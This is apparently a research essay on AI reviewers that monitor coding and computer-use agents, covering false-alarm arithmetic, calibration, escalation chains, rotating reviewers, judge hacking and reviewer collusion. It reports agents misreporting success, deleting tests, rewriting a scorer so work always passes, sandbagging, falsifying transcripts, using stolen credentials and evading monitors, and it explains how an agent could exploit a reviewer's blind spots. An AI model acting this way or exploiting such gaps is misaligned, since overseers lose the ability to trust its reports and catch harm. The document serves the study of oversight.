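In the example, the odds that a flag is real are 1/999 × 90, or about 1 to 11. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of real flags to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 47%. When bad actions are this rare, a low false alarm rate matters far more than a high detection rate for making the flags worth reading.

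A false alarm rate of 1% per action is much worse than 1% per session. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions in a session, and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 87% of such sessions will contain at least one.

Some kinds of misconduct are much more common than one in a thousand. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. At a base rate of 2%, about 65% of the flags from the reviewer in the example would be real. A reviewer that is nearly useless for finding rare sabotage could therefore still be very useful for finding oversold work.

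### Five AI auditors and a set of labelled logs

Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers on transcripts from MALT, METR's collection of logs of leading models working through its benchmark tasks. Human reviewers labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour in October 2025, and METR tested how well AI models could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of METR's original reviewers (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

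At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' news summary of the study, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98% and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches. If the false alarm rate is 5%, that ratio means that 3% to 4% of the transcripts contain misbehavior. If the share were 2%, the figure Zhang found, there would be about 5,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

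Some of the reward hacking was easy to recognise because the agent's chain of thought revealed it. For example, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass, and wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would accept every submission. All the reviewers flagged this case.

The sandbagging cases were synthetic. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task, then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. A detection rate of 80% on such cases may not carry over to a model that underperforms without being told to and tries to look normal. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to identify models that a separate team had trained to underperform. Methods that relied only on what the models wrote failed, because the models imitated weaker ones very closely and gave no obvious hints. Methods that used the models' internal activity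 were much more promising.

The study also provides little evidence about weaker reviewers. The agents in the logs date from October 2025 or earlier, and three of the five reviewers were newer than all of them. The study didn't test any panels either. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's prompt to make the results comparable. A panel needs a rule for such refusals, because if it counts a missing verdict as approval, refusing to label a bad case has the same effect as approving it.

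Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough where a reviewer must catch nearly every bad case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anybody to know which flags are real. It needs only the reviewer's two error rates:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

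If a reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 6.5% of transcripts, the estimated base rate is 2%. But this estimate is sensitive to small errors in calibration. If the false alarm rate on these transcripts is really 4%, the base rate is 3.3%, and if it is 6%, the base rate is 0.7%.

### What went wrong when AI read 1,300 transcripts

The Hugging Face investigation shows how AI readers perform on a real incident, where, unlike in MALT, people haven't already labelled the bad transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the hacking agents' transcripts, often with one instance directing a large tree of others. The analysis cost $400,000, which OpenAI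 covered with free credits. That is about $300 per transcript, though the total also includes analysing more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check it by hand, but short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to rely substantially on the AI readers.

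METR caught some of the AI readers' errors. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that there were other errors it never found. It judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

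More seriously for oversight, the readers often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocuous description. The reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either reader was trying to mislead. This is only one case, but the second opinion made the review worse because both readers gave too much weight to the agents' justifications.

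Checks against known facts were more informative. The investigators tested their method for reconstructing when each action took place by comparing its results with exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. They checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. Both checks needed only a small sample and did not depend on an AI reader's judgment of what an agent had meant.

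Reviewers also depend on the transcript being accurate. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record. The falsifications that the investigators found were all small-scale experiments and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that tampering might leave no trace in the transcript if it were successful enough. Adding reviewers can't solve this problem if they all read the same altered record. They need at least one source of evidence that the agent can't change.

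### How to calibrate a reviewer

A developer can measure a reviewer's error rates before relying on it. The developer first collects harmless cases, preferably from the agent's real work. For a target false alarm rate of 1%, the developer ranks these cases by suspicion score and sets the threshold so that only the top 1% are flagged. With 1,000 harmless cases, that is ten flags, and the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Lower rates take many more cases to establish. A reviewer would have to process about 3,000 harmless cases without flagging any before the developer could be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was below 0.1%.

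Reviewers that learn from examples also need harmless examples in their training. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Under the first two reward schemes they tried, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing pairs of investigations gave a more robust reward, but they still had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false alarms low.

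Known bad cases are harder to collect. In the opening example, the reviewer clears 98,911 actions, ten of which are bad. Someone who read a random 1,000 of these would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the bad ones. So developers usually have to plant bad cases or reuse records of past incidents, and the detection rate they measure depends on how closely those cases resemble what the agent would do.

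Even expert answers can be a poor standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges of clinical notes, the records of what a doctor and patient discussed. They checked 98 reference notes by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They also had two AI models grade the importance of various details, and the models' agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 when models were given a written definition of each grade, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more items. Labels from several graders are of little use for setting a threshold unless the graders apply the same definition.

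After setting the threshold, the developer has to test it on different cases, since a threshold nearly always looks better on the cases used to set it. The developer must also repeat the process whenever the agent, the reviewer or the product changes. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

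A change to the reviewer can be just as disruptive. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes AI evaluators that check the answers of MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers and pupils. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The answers had not become worse, but the team spent considerable time confirming that. A panel that uses models from several vendors is exposed to such changes more often, although a sudden difference between one member and the others could help reveal them.

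### Twenty-one evaluators and too many flags

MagicSchool's evaluators had a more persistent problem with false alarms. Over six months they made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second AI judge check each reported failure, and it confirmed 6% of them.

The team then recalibrated 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error. They chose the best judge model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that minor or debatable faults would pass. For 16 of the evaluators, they also used a panel of three to five runs of the same model, which reported a failure only if every run did. The runs were sequential and stopped at the first pass, so checking most answers cost little more than a single run.

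On 2,482 test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while confirmed faults rose from 24 to 43, so the share of flags that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%. The 43 faults amount to roughly one in 1,200 of the evaluators' 52,000 verdicts on these cases, which makes them about as rare as in the opening example.

The team changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the panels. Repeated runs can remove random errors, and the original flags were often not reproducible. But two evaluators that used a single run found 30 of the 43 confirmed faults. One looked for answers that broke off abruptly and the other for badly formed answers. The evaluator that checked whether an answer had dealt with every request used a panel of five runs. All five agreed on 20 failures, all of which were false alarms.

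The recalibrated evaluators also caught all 570 severe failures the team created to test them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each evaluator had only 12 to 79 severe cases. A reviewer that detects 73.5% of severe failures would still catch 12 out of 12 about once in 40 attempts. The team also made the cases deliberately unambiguous, partly with the same models that served as judges, and dropped any borderline ones. The test therefore doesn't measure how many moderate faults the new instructions let through.

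This is a reasonable trade for MagicSchool, because its evaluators show staff which problems are worth fixing rather than blocking answers, and missing a few instances of a recurring fault does little harm. But a reviewer of a capable agent may have only one chance to catch a harmful action. If the reviewer is told to pass anything debatable, an agent could get sabotage through by making it look debatable. Rohlfs and colleagues also report that five other evaluators, which check whether a model has kept to its task and instructions, have not yet reached the accuracy the team wanted. Those five probably come closest to the job of reviewing an agent.

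### Faults that leave nothing to read

The false alarms from the panel of five may reflect a wider difficulty in judging whether something is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this using pairs of clinical notes that differed in one respect. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in another 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

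Eight judge designs scored from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When judges saw a single note, as they would in practice, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones. Changing the wording, taking a vote and automatically optimising the prompt led judges to flag more or fewer notes overall, but did not make omissions usefully detectable. Condorcet's formula predicts this result for voting, because a majority of reviewers who are each right half the time is also right half the time.

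Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge has no text to examine when something is left out. Two methods that replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with specific checks did better. Both list the facts established in the consultation, then look for each one in the note. One method does this in a series of separate steps, and the other in a single request to the model.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Catches in 1,000 notes, 100 with an omission | False alarms in the same notes |
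|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 25 | 24 |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 37 | 56 |

The single request finds more omissions and costs about a tenth as much per note, but more than half of its flags would be false at this base rate. The separate steps produce fewer flags, and each names the missing fact, so it is quicker to check. Both methods miss most omissions. They also fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note.

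None of the thresholds from this benchmark carried over to notes from commercial products. When Fox and colleagues set a new threshold for the single-request method on those notes, it found more omissions than the best of the eight original judges, with half as many false alarms.

Agents can also do harm by leaving something out, such as not running a test, not asking for permission or not reporting that a file was missing. A reviewer that looks only for suspicious commands could easily overlook these omissions. The clinical results suggest giving the reviewer a list of steps that the task requires and asking about each one, although nobody in these studies tried this on agents. People may also be useful here because they may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors.

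### Passing flagged cases upward

In the opening example, bad actions make up 0.1% of all actions but 8% of flagged ones, so a person who reads only flagged cases works with a much higher base rate. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks the 1,089 flagged actions, and its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, it confirms 81 of the bad actions and only ten of the harmless ones. But if it also flags half of the harmless actions that the first reviewer flagged, about 500 false alarms remain.

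Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, tested escalating cases from an AI reviewer to people. The agents under review sometimes pursued a hidden harmful aim, such as leaking private data, while using software tools or operating a computer. People could discuss a case with the AI reviewer before reaching a new judgment. Kale and colleagues report that escalation worked best when people saw only the cases the AI reviewer had already flagged, which raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

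How the AI reviewer read the record also mattered. A design that combined hierarchical and sequential reading consistently beat the standard ones, and allowed weaker models to monitor stronger agents. Giving reviewers more information about the agent helped less than the researchers had expected. Detection fell substantially when agents knew that they were being monitored. Tests in which the agent doesn't know about the review may therefore overstate how well it will work in practice. (A later section considers what happens as the gap in ability grows.)

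OpenAI applies the same principle inside the company, with four automated layers before a person responds. The benefit of several layers is easy to calculate for an imaginary chain of three, in which each layer passes on 95% of the bad actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones:

| Still flagged | Bad actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 99,900 |
| After layer 1 | 95 | 4,995 |
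| After layer 2 | 90 | 250 |
| After layer 3 | 86 | 12 |

People would read 98 cases, and 86 of them would be real. The expensive third layer would handle only 340 actions. This calculation again assumes that the layers' errors are independent. If layers 2 and 3 each forward 30% of the harmless actions they receive, because those actions look suspicious to every layer, people would read about 535 cases to find the same 86. Each layer also clears some bad actions, which later layers then never see.

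OpenAI tests its chain on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal activity, and uses red-teaming to look for weaknesses as an adversary would. It can estimate the chain's detection rate from the recorded and simulated cases, while the audits show how the chain behaves on current work, which may differ from those cases.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a three-week test by outsiders of an earlier version of the system, as it stood in July. The testers found several weaknesses that could in principle have let agents avoid monitoring. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

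A main aim of that exercise was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. Tests of a reviewer's accuracy usually don't measure this, because the reviewer receives every test case. If the imaginary chain above covered only 80% of an agent's actions, and bad actions were spread evenly, its overall detection rate would fall from 86% to 69%. If the agent could choose which actions went unmonitored, all of the bad ones could be in the remaining 20%.

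## What does rotating the reviewers add?

Even when reviewers see every action, an agent can learn what a particular reviewer overlooks. Rotation could make this harder by varying which reviewer sees which piece of work. People propose it for three purposes. In training, it might stop the agent from adapting to one reviewer's quirks. In use, it might prevent a lasting relationship between the agent and a reviewer, which is why some government agencies rotate their officials. It could also catch more kinds of fault than one reviewer can, while the developer still pays for only one review per action.

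No published trial seems to have compared rotating whole models as reviewers of an agent with using a fixed reviewer. *CyclicJudge* rotates whole models, but only to rank systems fairly on a benchmark. The case for rotation therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments with related methods.

### One blind reviewer among three

Suppose three reviewers each detect 80% of an agent's faults, but during training the agent learns to present its work in a way that one of them always accepts. In the table, errors are assumed to be independent across reviews, and a repeated fault counts as caught if a reviewer flags it at least once.

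| Arrangement | Reviews per action | Single faults caught | Faults repeated three times caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blind reviewer every time | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| One sound reviewer every time | 1 | 80% | 99% |
| Random rotation | 1 | 53% | 90% |
| Fixed turns | 1 | 53% on average | 96% |
| All three, any flag counts | 3 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Under random rotation, the chance of catching a single fault is the average of 80%, 80% and 0%, or 53%. The chance that a fault occurring three times goes undetected is 0.47³, or about 10%. When all three reviewers read every action, a fault goes undetected only if both sound reviewers miss it, which happens 4% of the time.

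Rotation doesn't make the average review better. A developer who picked one reviewer at random and kept it would also have a 53% chance of catching a single fault. But a third of the time that reviewer would be the blind one, which would miss every repetition, so the chance of catching a fault repeated three times would be only 66%.

A fixed rotation does better than a random one if the three faults fall on three consecutive turns. But an agent that could predict the rotation could save its faults for the blind reviewer, and the detection rate would fall to zero. With a random rotation, the agent can't choose which reviewer sees a fault.

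Reviewers may also be consistent, meaning that a reviewer that misses a fault once will always miss it. In that case, random rotation catches 84% of faults repeated three times, and approaches 96% as the faults keep recurring. A single sound reviewer catches 80% however often they recur. Rotation therefore covers more kinds of fault with the same number of reviews.

Rotation therefore suits repeated faults, such as overselling finished work, much better than a single irreversible act, such as sending out stolen credentials. It would let 47% of such acts through, and catching the agent later would not undo the damage. If 1% of an agent's actions are irreversible and the developer can recognise them in advance, sending those to all three reviewers and each of the rest to one reviewer in rotation requires an average of only 1.02 reviews per action.

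Random rotation can also help identify the blind reviewer, because each reviewer gets a random sample of the same work. Suppose 2% of actions are bad and every reviewer has a false alarm rate of 1%. Over 1,000 actions each, a sound reviewer raises about 26 flags and the blind one about 10. If only one action in a thousand is bad, they raise about 11 and 10, which is too small a difference to notice.

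### What training does to a fixed judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding any answer accepted by a fixed judge that had no answer key. With one judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so the judge had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model made no clear gain with either reward.

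Judges of similar size differed widely in how easily they were fooled. When the smaller model trained against a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%. With a Llama judge of 8 billion parameters, it rose from 28% to 76%, and with an OLMo judge of 7 billion, from 27% to 89%. A developer who knows which judge is hardest to fool may do better to use only that judge than to alternate it with others.

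Wang also shows that a judge can accept a wrong answer that contains no trick. In one answer that the Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. Rotation would help with such an answer only if another reviewer happened to check the sum.

Other weaknesses are real quirks, where a judge accepts a type of answer that contains no solution at all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of these a model would exploit first. For each type of empty answer they calculated

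exposure = how often the model produces it before training × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the model learned to exploit a judge's weakness in 12 of them. The weakness it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Testing a judge without looking at the agent's habits would therefore often point to the wrong weakness. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the model seldom earned a reward honestly. In two further runs, blocking the weakness that the model had exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 training steps, and the model exploited another weakness instead.

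The experiment used one small model and only mathematics. The researchers had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training, because without them it exploited nothing within 300 steps. But the results suggest how rotation might work. Suppose one of three reviewers accepts a type of empty answer 90% of the time and the other two each accept it 3% of the time. Rotating all three instead of using only the first lowers the average acceptance rate from 90% to 32%. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so rotation would nearly triple that time.

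Rotation might prevent exploitation entirely where honest work earns more reward. A type of answer spreads in training only if it earns more reward than the model's average answer. The vulnerable judges at first accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems, so an empty answer that succeeded 32% of the time could still spread. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, so the same empty answer would not spread. If all three reviewers had the same quirk, rotation would change nothing.

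*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues that come close to this situation. When a faulty checker always rewarded a particular feature of an answer, the model's accuracy ended below 1% after training, compared with 86% under a correct checker. The model did not learn to exploit a fault that worked only half the time. Some other faults only made the model stop improving. For those, alternating the faulty checker with a trusted one every 10 steps let the model keep improving, though more slowly than under a correct checker. Preventing a collapse in accuracy required using the trusted checker every 2 steps, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

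If three reviewers took turns, a faulty one would supply only a third of the rewards. That might be few enough to prevent a collapse if the other two were as dependable as the trusted checker in the experiment. But a habit that survived training would still get past the faulty reviewer whenever its turn came.

The developer would also have to rotate the reviewers often. Gupta and Joshi cite another study, in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models took between 68 and 478 training steps to exploit six of them, and never exploited the other two. If the developer changed the reviewer only every few hundred steps, it could easily be too late.

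### Rotation as a cheap average

Over many training steps, randomly drawn reviewers give an answer the same average score as the whole panel would. Rotation therefore has the same limits as averaging the whole panel's scores, though it takes less compute and is noisier.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse those limits. In the simplest version of their model,

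judge's score = true quality + shared error + judge's own error

If J judges have independent errors of their own, then

variance of the panel's error = variance of shared error + (variance of own error) / J

Adding judges reduces only the second term, and disagreement among them gives no warning of an error they share.

Searching for high scores makes this worse. Suppose an agent produces K answers and the panel selects the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the panel's error and the errors follow a bell curve, the panel overrates the selected answer by at most

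√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from any constant bias on that task. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is shared. With 32 answers to choose from, the limit is 2.6 points for one judge, 1.6 for five judges and 1.2 for an unlimited number. With 1,000 answers, the limit for an unlimited number of judges rises to 1.7.

Afrin and Shihab tested this on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a very small model. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. Perfect selection would have reached 37%. The five judges together did about 3 percentage points better than the typical single judge and overrated the selected answers less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than a plain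 average.

Rotation doesn't protect a single choice like this, because one judge makes it and nothing offsets that judge's errors. In training, the errors can average out over many steps. But Afrin and Shihab's guarantees don't cover an agent that keeps training against its judges, because the training can change which errors the judges make.

Earlier evidence from training was more hopeful. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers trained language models against groups of reward models, which predict human preferences, and optimised conservatively so that a high score from one member was not enough. This usually worked better than using a single reward model. With a suitable penalty for drifting from the starting model, it eliminated overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. However, Afrin and Shihab cite other work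 in which models could still exploit faults shared by every member of a group.

### Rotating the criteria or the prompt

The nearest thing to a trial of rotating reviewers in training keeps one judge and varies which criteria count toward the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, scored each answer against a list of criteria. At each training step, the researchers left a random part of the list, usually 30% or 50%, out of the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, checked the results.

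The stronger judge's score for the largest model on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full list of criteria, and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out at each step. Late in training, the average score was 57.4 with half left out, compared with 50.4 for the full list. This 7-point gain was the largest, and the same model gained only 2 points on medical questions. Changing the criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Leaving out 60% of them did slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

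Near-duplicate criteria weakened the effect. If two criteria reward the same habit and each is independently dropped half the time, at least one of them remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria together. Rotating reviewers probably has the same weakness, since a reviewer may be replaced by another that rewards the same habit.

Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe AgentTune, an agent-training library that picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that the agent can't adapt to one fixed prompt. They don't report a measurement of the feature's effect where they describe it. Changing the prompt also doesn't fix the judge's underlying weaknesses, and some prompts are much worse than others, as Jha's backdoor experiment showed.

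Rotating the models does not fix gaps in the criteria they share. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against one judge and checked them with three leading models from different families. The trained models exploited stronger training judges less, but still exploited them. When the criteria omitted important faults, judges that followed the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges that worked without them preferred the original. Reviewers in a rotation will all make this mistake if they follow the same incomplete criteria.

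At least one reviewer should stay out of the rotation as a check on whether the others still work. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a small judge eventually earned very high scores from it, while their scores fell with a stronger judge that had no influence on training.

### Why officials are an imperfect model

Some agencies rotate their staff to prevent regulatory capture. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, explain that regulators who work with an industry for a long time can adopt its way of thinking without realising it. They propose rotating AI overseers too, partly to keep them from becoming too closely fitted to known patterns of misconduct. This argument explains why rotation might work but doesn't measure how well it works, even for people.

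Rotation also loses expertise. An official who has spent years on one company may know which of its accounts deserve a second look, and a newcomer has to learn this. Rotation helps if familiarity does more harm by making officials lenient than good by making them knowledgeable.

AI reviewers can pass on written notes immediately, but they can still lose expertise when rotated. Advani's detectors of false success, for example, became much less accurate when moved between airline and retail customer service. Rotating such specialists across different kinds of work would waste the training that makes them useful.

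The comparison with officials fails in more basic ways too. Transferring an official ends a relationship with a company that took time to build. A model that starts each review with no memory of earlier ones has no such relationship to end. In training, the agent adapts to a reviewer that stays the same. A new official is also a different person, whereas a second copy of the same model has the same blind spots as the first.

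AI reviewers can also adopt the agent's point of view while reading a single transcript, as METR found in the Hugging Face investigation. Rotation can't prevent this. It is more likely to help against familiarity that builds up over many cases, which can happen only if reviewers remember earlier reviews or share notes that the agent can influence.

### What a change of reviewer costs

Each reviewer in a rotation needs its own threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) calibrated every judge separately for every training environment, because the judges used different parts of a 0-to-10 scale. A score of 5 may be alarming from one judge and routine from another. A developer with five reviewers and four kinds of work needs 20 thresholds. Setting each one with 1,000 harmless cases takes 20,000 reviews, and updating one model means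 repeating 4,000 of them.

Even calibrated reviewers can apply different standards. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts that researchers have planted in machine-learning tasks. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of the runs. But on one type of task, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.52, compared with 0.87 overall, because they used different thresholds for telling a real effect from noise. If such judges took turns, the same behavior could pass with one and fail with the other.

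If reviewers' standards differ, training would reward an agent for drawing a lenient one. Yang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by scoring all the answers to a question on the same criteria within each step, to keep the comparison fair. A developer who rotates reviewers could similarly have one reviewer score all the answers being compared, and change reviewers only between steps.

Rotation is harder on long tasks because a reviewer may need to know what happened earlier. In the example of the stolen password file, only a reviewer that saw both the copying and the upload would recognise the theft. If a random draw assigns each step to one of three reviewers, the chance that the same reviewer gets both steps is one in three. If a fault is spread over three steps, the chance that the same reviewer gets all of them is one in nine.

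New reviewers could read the whole record before they take over, but the total amount of reading grows quickly. In a session of 200 steps of equal length, a single reviewer reads 200 steps. If the reviewer changes every 50 steps and each newcomer starts from the beginning, together they read 500. If the reviewer changes at every step, they read 20,100. A summary would reduce the reading, but its writer could leave out an important detail.

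Changing reviewers only between tasks avoids the handover. This works well when tasks are short and numerous, since another reviewer will soon have a chance to catch a repeated fault. On a task that lasts for days, a reviewer that can't recognize a fault could miss it from start to finish, so the developer would still need a second reviewer for any irreversible step.

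## Could the reviewers collude with the agent?

A second reviewer makes an irreversible step safer only if it flags the faults it notices. It might approve bad work out of habit or because it is colluding with the agent, and the remedy depends on the reason.

In agreed collusion, the agent and a reviewer exchange messages and agree to let something through. Restricting their communication can prevent this, and rewarding whoever reports the deal can break it up. In tacit cooperation, they exchange no messages, but each acts expecting the other to cooperate. Idowu and colleagues describe firms that do this by observing and matching each other's moves. Restricting communication does little to stop tacit cooperation, so the developer has to change the reviewers' incentives or the information they have. A reviewer can also be lenient without cooperating with the agent, approving bad work because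 of its own habits, such as the favouritism toward similar models that Goel and colleagues measured. Rewards for reporting a deal don't help there because no deal exists, and the remedy is better training or a different reviewer.

Tacit cooperation and shared habits can look the same from outside. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment on people, and measured the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. When told simply to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on one set of questions and clearly worse on the other. Models from the same family matched more often, and extra reasoning didn't help. This looks more like shared habit than strategy, because the models had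 the biggest advantage over people when nobody had asked them to coordinate.

### Learning to approve unseen work

AI reviewers can start accepting each other's work without the required checks, even without being told to. Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, for ten rounds. An agent may accept work only after reading its complete log, but the log is far too long to send, so the agent should always reject. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the real quality of the work. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this game and found that the work was right 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule was repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong. In 93.6% of Shi and colleagues' runs, across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the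 log.

Few of these cases involve an explicit agreement. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined 45 pairs of agents that had started accepting work they had not seen in a version of the game. Nine pairs began with an explicit agreement, and Cahyono classes the other 36 as cases of an agent privately relaxing the rule.

Accepting was a sensible adaptation at first, as Cahyono acknowledges, because the rule was impossible to satisfy and the work was usually good. A panel is also different because the agent doesn't review its reviewers. But the problem with feedback carries over. Suppose a reviewer hasn't examined the evidence. Rejecting earns it 1 point if the work is bad and costs it 1 point if the work is good. Accepting earns 1 point if the work is good and costs 1 + λ points if it is bad, where λ is an extra penalty. If a share p of the work is good, Luo and colleagues show that accepting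 everything pays better whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

If 87% of the work is good, the extra penalty has to be at least 11 points to prevent this. The minimum rises to 96 points if 98% is good, and to about 2,000 if 99.9% is good. The better an agent usually behaves, the more this kind of feedback rewards a reviewer for not checking the work.

Luo and colleagues addressed this by rewarding verdicts based on evidence. In their training, an agent lost a point for accepting work without the log and lost nothing for rejecting it. With the log, it gained a point for a right verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. This reduced the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unseen work from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss of skill at the tasks. Once the log arrived, the trained agents still accepted work about as often as before. The experiment used one model and one game. A simple program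 could check whether the log had arrived, but it is much harder to check whether a reviewer has understood a long transcript.

### Drexler's conditions

Whether AI systems would deliberately collude is an older debate. Many safety researchers assumed that superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people) would inevitably act as one if set to check each other. Eric Drexler disputed this in a 2019 report and restated his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, which the last column of the table applies to a panel.

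| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | In a panel of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Usually only a few reviewers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it | Depends on the aggregation rule |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Often different developers, but similar training and the same instructions |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Reviewers can work apart, but they must all read what the agent wrote |
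| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, little visible | Depends on whether reviewers remember earlier cases |
| Everybody knows the situation | No shared knowledge of it | Reviewers usually know that they are judging an AI agent |

Drexler opposes the claim that no arrangement can prevent collusion, so he only has to show that some can. He also argues that the conditions that help prevent collusion require little sacrifice, since designers have other reasons to use varied critics, limited communication and fixed models that treat each problem separately.

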